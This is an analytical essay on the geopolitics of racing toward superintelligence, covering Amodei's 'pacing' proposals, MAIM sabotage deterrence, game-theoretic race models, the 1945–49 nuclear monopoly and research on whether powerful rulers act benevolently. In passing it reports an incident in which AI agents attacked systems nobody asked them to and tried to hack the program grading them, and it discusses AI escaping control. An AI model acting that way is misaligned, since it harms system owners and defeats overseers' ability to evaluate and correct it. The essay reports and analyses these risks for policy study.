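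Amodei accepts that AI might escape control but denies that this is inevitable or even probable. He disputes the usual argument for catastrophe, which assumes that a powerful AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal. He argues that real models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that training then selects among these. He concedes that some of the resulting behaviour could still be destructive, so he treats misalignment as a real risk that developers can reduce with careful work.

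Some defenders think the lead makes that careful work possible. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The United States, according to the post, could have a large lead and slow down at the crucial moment, "though whether they actually would is another question."

One reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the real disagreement is about which danger is bigger. Amodei may think permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than loss of control, while Tegmark's supporters think the opposite. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad and racing would cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 50% to 20%. Racing would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of losing control by less than 30 percentage points. Amodei could plausibly believe the increase would be that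 small, but Tegmark could not, because he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time. The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to racing is to let China win, which Tegmark rejects.

### From racing to pacing

Amodei's position changed considerably during 2026. In January he called stopping AI or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He argued that denying them chips would give democracies a buffer of a few years, and that democracies could use part of that time to build AI more carefully. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons.

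By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

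He had not supported a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
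3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. On the second, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

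The ceiling is less strict if Chinese companies rely on copying American ones. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and slows to half speed. If China keeps going at full speed, it catches up in 16 months. But if half of China's progress comes from copying, that half slows too, so China moves at three-quarters speed and needs 32 months. *America First*, a newsletter essay, similarly suggests, explicitly as speculation, that American companies could slow down together and keep their lead because foreign open models would slow down too. Still, Anthropic cannot easily maintain both that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models and that they would keep racing ahead if American companies slowed down.

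Critics attacked the essay from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it conceded too much to China, while Shultz accused Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War and of implying, without evidence, that Chinese developers do not care about alignment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the leading company. Altman and Elon Musk, two of Amodei's main competitors, responded favourably.

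In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He wrote that the company aims to set an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, for instance because good researchers prefer to work for careful companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

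The denial concerns competition between companies. Between countries, Amodei still wants democracies to be first. In the same essay, he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he supports both talks with China and continued controls on chips. Those two policies can coexist, since the United States flew a joint space mission with the Soviet Union in 1975 while restricting exports of military technology. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the American and Chinese governments to use a dialogue planned for September 2026 to discuss loss of control and the pace of AI, though it did not expect a treaty. According to Amodei, the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

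A hotline falls far short of an agreement to stop dangerous AI, and a lead alone would not stop it either. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, democracies are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China matches America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. The coalition would have until then to persuade China to accept limits, or to become strong enough to impose them.

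## How would rivals respond to a bid for decisive advantage?

China would be planning its response while the democracies decided how to use their lead. It could speed up its own AI development, steal technology it could not build, sabotage American data centres, or go to war before the lead became decisive. Any of these could cause a catastrophe that the leader had set out to prevent.

Good intentions offer little protection, because rivals cannot see them. A government would buy the same chips, build the same data centres and make the same promises whether it wanted to make the world safe or to rule it. Even a rival that trusted the current American president would have to worry about the next one. Critch similarly expected labs to race harder if they learned that a competitor planned to disable them. States have the same reason to be afraid, and they could also respond with military force.

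### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to defeat the case for an American race to superintelligence using that case's own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give whichever state built it first a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect the following:

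1. A rival has to treat an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, because success would cancel its nuclear deterrent.
2. The rival has to act before the project succeeds, since afterwards it will be helpless. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike.
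3. The United States could escape this danger in only three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and power use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.
4. If the project survives, its makers have to control what they build. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, and a sudden leap is when control is hardest.
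5. If they do control it, the few people in charge have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country has over everyone else.

Spying makes the leader's position worse. Racing gains the leader little if rivals can steal the project's work, but preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack.

The second step is the most doubtful. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, but the players didn't face the losses of a real war. A real government would have to accept a serious risk of war with the United States now to avoid a defeat that might never come. Few governments are likely to be sure enough to do that, because they would need to be very confident that superintelligence was close and would be decisive.

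The argument also applies only to people who accept both assumptions. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

### Threatening to break the leader's AI

Some strategists want to make the threat of preventive attack a policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that looked likely to win sole control of superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

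MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and end with physical attacks on data centres. The main red line would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They hope the threat would deter rivals for some years, until states could verify that nobody was crossing that line.

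Under MAIM, rivals could block even a benevolent leader's bid for decisive advantage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. It adds that even America's allies would have reason to worry about a recursion, because they would suffer too if the Americans lost control of it.

**Would sabotage work?** Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are huge and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both may be right, because spoiling one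 training run is much easier than shutting down an industry. But leads are now so short that a saboteur could erase a rival's lead by delaying it a few months.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country threatened with an attack on its AI programme may as well carry on, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a country towards less dangerous methods, and that protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down. Their answer is fair if safer methods would also produce an AI worth having, but weaker if only a recursion can win the race.

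Rivals may not know when to attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government may miss the signs until it has already lost, or misread them and bomb a data centre built for ordinary cloud computing. METR took eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, even with the company's cooperation.

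Rivals may also have little time to respond. One critic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) thinks an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

**Could escalation be prevented?** If each side expects an attack as it nears superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first. Rehman and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that agreed red lines and a known escalation ladder would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, finding that both racing and deterrence raise the risk of escalation. But it predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous AI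 easier to build. Barnett and Scher add that such a regime is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China has hundreds.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, then hide, disperse and harden their own so that an attack would fail. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. He thinks these measures would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country power over the rest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and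 Promoting Stability*, likewise put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. If Mazarr is right about the small steps, rivals have much less to fear from a leader, but nobody will gain the power to stabilize the world. He wrote before the acceleration that Amodei and METR described in late 2026, which makes a sudden lead somewhat easier to imagine.

### A race that both sides expect to lose

Each side may keep racing even if it expects the race to end badly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a game between two governments, each deciding when to deploy AGI. The game has five quantities:

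- V is what AGI is worth if it works.
- π is the probability that it is aligned. This rises with the time spent on safety research, though each extra year adds less than the one before.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- I is the cost of deploying.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. Tan expects it to be close to zero.

The player who deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. Both include the same term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because a misaligned AGI would ruin both countries whichever of them built it. This term cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, so the size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect the choice.

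Going first is better than going second when V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). But going first has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is usually a much higher threshold. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose AGI is worth 200, a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000, deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80%, and the loser gets no share. The suicide region then runs from 12.5 to 262.5, so 200 is well inside it. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or both of two assumptions.

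| | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally careful | −50 | −200 | 150 |
| Catastrophe costs twice as much | −250 | −400 | 150 |
| Rival's AGI only 60% likely to be aligned | −50 | −400 | 350 |
| Both changes together | −250 | −800 | 550 |

Doubling the cost of catastrophe makes everyone worse off but leaves the advantage of going first at 150.

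The third row shows what Tan calls "benevolent preemption". A government that believes its rival is less careful has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety, which here is 1,000 × 0.2, or 200. This government would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose 210 by going first and 400 by letting its rival do so. The last row shows that the more it fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to go first.

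The calculation is the same whether or not the belief is true. Each government may think it is the careful one, but they cannot both be right. The result is a form of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most confident of several well-meaning actors goes ahead when it should not. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in Amodei, Altman and Musk, though Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy.

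The model compares going first with going second but leaves out the option of neither side deploying. Each side would then get zero, which is better than −50, so a government that was sure its rival would wait should wait too.

Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather cooperate and cheats only from fear that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. In their example of how fear could start a race, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It goes ahead, although it would have preferred that nobody did.

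How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how bad it is to come second. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is much higher in the first row of the table, where two governments are equally likely to finish first if both race, and each needs to be at least 60% sure that the other will hold back.

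Katzke and Futerman think verification could create enough trust. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and it would be separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check it without learning many military secrets. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs automated research.

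Tan is more pessimistic about trust, because the model starts with a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will continue. Good monitoring would calm the race while both sides were far from the finish. But once it showed that one side was close, the other might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, because it would raise D without changing the prize. Amodei's call for a slowdown after the incident with the swarm of AI agents is some evidence against this. But he wanted the slowdown to last no longer than the American lead, as Tan's model would predict.

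Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make each developer post a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Removing the distortion entirely would require a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but a smaller one would help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 49% of the prize. A benevolent leader might be happy to promise that much, but the promise would only work if its rival believed it.

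### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use "trampling" to mean an attack on another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean a decision not to trample anyone even when AI has made it easy. A leader who wants rivals to believe in its restraint faces two problems.

Power changes how much a penalty hurts. A trillion-dollar fine would be painful for the United States today, but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. Governments also change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or may have a change of mind once nobody can resist.

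These problems weaken most of the usual ways states show good faith. Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Sacrifices made to show good faith work no better, because an aggressive government would make them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until its AI is ready.

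A more promising option is a deposit, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked anyone. America might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to strike the host and the country it was attacking at the same time.

Physical limits would be stronger still, if they worked. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and AI systems that refuse to help with conquest. They also consider automatically shutting down important American systems, such as military data centres, if an American first strike is detected. All of these require technology that does not exist yet. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret weapons or models without these limits, which would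 be very hard to provide.

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose several milder steps. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could tighten its oversight of first strikes, covert action and secret weapons programmes. Diplomats could keep talking, so that rivals would notice if American aims changed. Patell and Guest do not think any one step would be enough, and they accept that all of them together might not be.

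Reassurance seems most likely to work when rivals are unsure. A Chinese leader who doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, or that it would last may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. This describes the present fairly well. But the reassurance would get weaker as America's lead became more obvious, which is when it would matter most.

Restraint also conflicts with stabilization. A leader who wants to prevent all dangerous AI development must be able to stop it in countries that refuse to stop it themselves. A weapon that fires only in self-defence cannot be used to destroy a foreign data centre, and an AI designed to respect sovereignty will not help anyone close one. The leader could promise to leave its rivals alone in everything except AI, much as Aschenbrenner proposes. But a country with no advanced AI of its own would then depend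 on the leader's goodwill indefinitely, and might regard that as a slow form of domination. The leader would be more convincing if it accepted the same limits itself, but it would then give up its decisive advantage.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb despite the Baruch Plan. Other countries knew that American bombs worked because the United States had used two on Japan.

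The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The stockpile held 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the American government later declassified. Few if any were ready for use in early 1947, and few aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

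The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of steps as well as the veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until international inspection was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bomb first, destroy existing bombs within three months, and set up controls afterwards. Each country was asking the other to make itself vulnerable first. The United States made agreement harder by testing an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll about two weeks after Bernard Baruch presented the plan. The Soviet Union, a closed country, would also have had to let inspectors travel freely, which would have revealed how weak it was and where to bomb it. At the end of 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not control Soviet bombs without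 Soviet acceptance.

A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and his spies were already supplying him with American designs.

Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. He argued that America and its allies should form a world federation and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. In a private letter of 1948, he accepted that such a war would probably mean the Soviet occupation and ruin of Western Europe, but still thought it worth fighting. In a BBC interview in 1959, he said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but that nobody should make a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Russell wanted to save humanity from nuclear war, and his plan shows how benevolent preemption can lead a humane person to recommend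 a catastrophe.

The American government had several reasons not to follow his advice. It had too few bombs to be sure of winning. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war and could not protect Western Europe from the Soviet army. It did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were, and would have had to occupy a vast country to keep them closed. Many Americans would also have found a surprise attack repugnant, as a major policy paper acknowledged in 1950. The government also thought it had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

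The Soviet response is mixed evidence for the theories about how AI rivals would behave. Stalin did not launch the preventive war that Katzke and Futerman's argument might lead one to expect. He raced, spied and relied on his army in Europe to deter an American attack. He was not easily intimidated either. In 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, he blockaded the western half of Berlin.

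AI differs from the bomb in two ways that would make a leader stronger. AI can speed up AI research, whereas a stock of bombs did not help anyone design better ones. Advanced AI might also be able to inspect factories and police countries, which bombs cannot do, and so supply much of what the United States lacked in 1946.

Other differences make a bid for control more dangerous now. China and Russia can strike American cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. Even a friendly country would have reason to want the project stopped, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might escape its makers' control.

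Stalin could also risk waiting, because the United States had few bombs and its four-year monopoly did not make it unbeatable. A Chinese leader who believed that a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive would have much less reason to be patient.

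## How likely is the leading actor to be benevolent?

Rivals cannot see a leader's intentions, so they have to judge it by the kind of actor it appears to be. Anyone hoping for a benevolent leader also has to guess who is likely to end up in control, and how such people behave once nobody can remove them.

### Who would end up in control

The most detailed recent attempt at the first guess is *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. The article also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

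Heads of government account for more than half of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

These numbers are one person's judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose guesses that contradict each other, but it adds no new evidence. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom.

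The 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people controls the future understates the problem for anyone hoping for a leader who stabilizes the world. The other 77% includes futures in which power stays spread out and nobody can stop every dangerous project. Suppose a large institution, such as an elected government or a coalition, takes control in 20% of cases and nobody does in the remaining 57%. If anyone controls the future, the chance that it is a group of fewer than 25 people is then 23/43, or 53%. The 20% is invented, but a leader strong enough to stabilize the world is more likely than average to come from the futures in which power is very concentrated.

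The route a leader takes to power is also evidence of their character. The head of a democratic government who ends up running the world with two dozen associates has usually escaped the constraints of elections, courts and a legislature deliberately. An autocrat may never have faced them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI, but adds that some might consider it only if they saw a clear opportunity. So even a person with no plans to rule is not a safe choice if they would have a good enough opportunity to seize power.

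Power might also become concentrated without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three forces that could reinforce one another. People could use AI to grab power over existing institutions. AI could make a few people so rich that they can bypass those institutions. And most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together to stop it. The experts Hadshar spoke to disagree about which of these forces matters most.

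In her fictional example, a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the American government puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 its executives could take over openly, but they do not need to, because they already get the decisions they want through thousands of slightly slanted recommendations. This route to power does not favour people willing to stage a coup, but nobody chose the executives for their kindness, and most of the public would not know there was anything to object to.

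### Does power make people worse?

The best-known evidence that power corrupts is poor. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid students to act as guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) found from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners. When Reicher and Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, published in 2006, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

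Later experiments used milder methods. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) asked 57 people to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, then had them draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of those who recalled being in someone else's power. The paper took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. But a project called Many Labs 3 retested the claim in 2016 with about 3,000 people at 20 universities and online, and found no reliable effect.

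Experiments with real money are more convincing. For *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had 478 people play a game in which a leader decided everyone's pay. Leaders could earn more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off. They did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In a second experiment with 240 people, those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but they also got worse as the game went on.

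DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found a more mixed pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*. They let people take up to ten points each from a shared pool. People who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of how important morality was to their identity. After writing about a time when they had power, those who cared less about being moral took about 7.5 points, and those who cared more took about 5.5. This suggests that power makes people freer to act on the values they already have. Each result comes from a single team and involves small stakes, so both are weak evidence about how someone would rule the world.

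Outside the laboratory, *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compared Indian politicians who won parliamentary elections with the runners-up. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. The difference held in very close elections, where winners and losers should be similar people, and it came from winners who became ministers. This is good evidence that office itself changes what people do, at least when they can profit from it.

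### Who seeks power?

If power mostly frees people to follow the values they already had, a lot depends on who gets it. Research suggests, somewhat reassuringly, that selfish people have little advantage in gaining it. *People with Disagreeable Personalities Do Not Have an Advantage in Pursuing Power at Work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) measured students' personalities before their careers began and checked how much power they had about 14 years later. Selfish and combative people had gained no more power than others. Intimidating people helped them, but being less generous hurt them about as much. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader.

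However, averages across ordinary workplaces may be a poor guide to people at the very top. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, assessed 203 managers and executives whose companies had picked them for training programmes. About 4%, or only eight people, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with about 1% of the public. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, collected experts' ratings of more than 150 election candidates around the world, including 14 autocrats. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and more narcissistic and psychopathic than the other candidates. Some of that difference may reflect the experts' opinions of the autocrats' politics.

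Most of these people competed under rules that punish obvious ruthlessness, where they had to win colleagues' trust. On the autocratic route, one of the two largest in nonplus's list, a leader has to survive purges instead.

### Have autocrats ruled well?

People who believe in benevolent autocrats usually cite economic growth, most often in Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. Growth is a poor measure of good intentions, but it is one of the few results economists can compare across hundreds of rulers.

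Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths is more or less random, so a change in economic growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They estimated that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six would raise growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect. They found this effect in autocracies but could not detect it in democracies.

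This result does little to support seeking a good autocrat, because it also means that a bad autocrat does much more damage than a bad prime minister, and there is little sign that anyone can tell good autocrats from bad ones in advance. Easterly (2011) argues in *Benevolent Autocrats* that economic growth varies far more within a single autocrat's time in power than between autocrats, so a few years of high growth are weak evidence of a good ruler.

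He also thinks people reason backwards from success stories. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 9 of 100 autocracies and 1 of 50 democracies grow spectacularly. Then 90% of the countries that grow spectacularly are autocracies, which makes autocracy look likely to produce such growth, even though 91% of autocracies don't achieve it.

*How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) tested whether autocrats improve economic growth, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It found that autocrats who oversaw unusually good growth were about as common as chance would predict, while those who oversaw unusually bad growth were more common than chance would predict.

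### Would a completely secure ruler be different?

All this evidence comes from people whose power was limited or under threat. In 2026, two writers on an internet forum debated whether any of it applies to a ruler backed by an obedient superintelligence. They exchanged drafts privately over a month, each revising to answer the other.

The optimist thinks that secure power would improve most people:

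1. Most people wish others well more than they wish them harm.
2. Past rulers did most of their harm because they were afraid, wanted scarce resources, or did not know what was going on.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, unimaginably rich and well informed.
4. Such a ruler would have centuries to reflect, with an honest adviser and plenty of critics, and would probably become a better person.

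On this basis, the optimist gives a 90–99% chance that one person's secure rule would turn out well or very well, and a 1–10% chance that it would turn out horribly. The optimist admits that these are guesses.

Sceptics reply that rulers have generally treated people worse the more power they had over them. Leopold II treated the Belgians decently, but in the Congo, where he had far more power, his agents killed and mutilated people to extract rubber. An optimist would say this happened because extracting rubber required people's labour, which an AI-assisted ruler would not need. But the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and this did not protect them, because settlers wanted their land. A ruler who needs nothing from people might keep them in luxury, or might create new beings that he likes better.

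The two disagree less than it seems. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it had good values of its own. The optimist argues that one-person rule is less dangerous than giving many people AI that could invent superweapons, which could be true even if the 90–99% estimate is much too high.

The first premise is plausible, but the people who gain control will not be a random sample. The optimist thinks that fewer than 1% of people are malevolent, meaning that their desire for others to suffer is stronger than their desire for others to do well. If a share m of people is malevolent, and they are k times as likely as others to gain control, the chance of a malevolent ruler is km / (km + 1 − m). The table sets m at 1%.

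| Malevolent people's advantage in gaining control | Chance of a malevolent ruler |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 4 times | 4% |
| 11 times | 10% |
| 30 times | 23% |
| 100 times | 50% |

The optimist's range therefore allows for an advantage of up to 11 times. That looks generous for an elected politician or a company executive, since the study of managers suggests about four times, but much less generous for an autocrat who rose by eliminating rivals. Nobody has good data on that case.

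A ruler who loves humanity might still hold a religious or political doctrine that makes life miserable for millions of people. Leopold's example also suggests that a ruler's goodwill can be limited to his own country. The optimist asks only that a ruler feel more goodwill than ill will. Benevolence, in the sense of giving real weight to everyone's interests, is a stricter standard that fewer people would meet.

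History gives the second premise some support, because autocrats have had good reason to be afraid. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 of them in coups by insiders. A ruler who expects a coup may well lock up innocent people as a precaution, which a ruler protected by a superintelligence would have no need to do.

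But fear of losing power cannot explain all selfish behavior by leaders. The leaders in Bendahan's game took more for themselves when they had more power, even though they could not lose their positions, and Leopold's throne in Belgium was also safe.

**Scarcity.** Optimists answer both cases by saying that those leaders had to give up something to be generous, whereas an AI-assisted ruler would give up almost nothing. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and the ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share ten times today's total output. This is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the ruler being very good.

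A ruler who is not malevolent might still neglect people. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worried that people who can no longer earn wages might starve, because rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would be cheap. Most citizens of rich countries are not malevolent, and they do give some aid, but they have other things on their minds, as a ruler of the world might. A ruler could prevent the starvation with a single order to a superintelligence, which is easier than reforming foreign aid, but would have to care enough to give it.

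The argument also fails if several AI-assisted rulers compete. Each would have a reason to spend everything on keeping up with the others, and those who cared least about ordinary people would have the most left to spend.

Subordinates often flatter autocrats by telling them only what they want to hear. In the late 1950s, a Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat deliveries in a year. He came close by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production, and he killed himself when the fraud came out. An honest superintelligence could have warned Khrushchev at once.

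However, aligned AI does what its controller intends, and some controllers will want flattery. The optimist thinks this would be harder than ordinary self-deception, because a ruler would have to tell the AI to soften the truth and would remember having done so. The sceptic expects rulers to insist on a yes-man from the start, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does. That dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it shows that governments want obedience, but not whether they also want flattery. A ruler could easily want an AI that obeys orders and is honest about meat production. Honesty about the ruler's own character would be harder to secure, because nobody could insist on it.

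The fourth premise, growth, has the least evidence. One reader of the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent, and that people usually examine their values because something in their lives has gone wrong. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish, and who never has to grow up unless he asks to. An adult ruler might likewise spend centuries enjoying himself. He might also adopt whatever philosophy his AI recommended, in which case the AI's makers would have unintentionally chosen the world's values.

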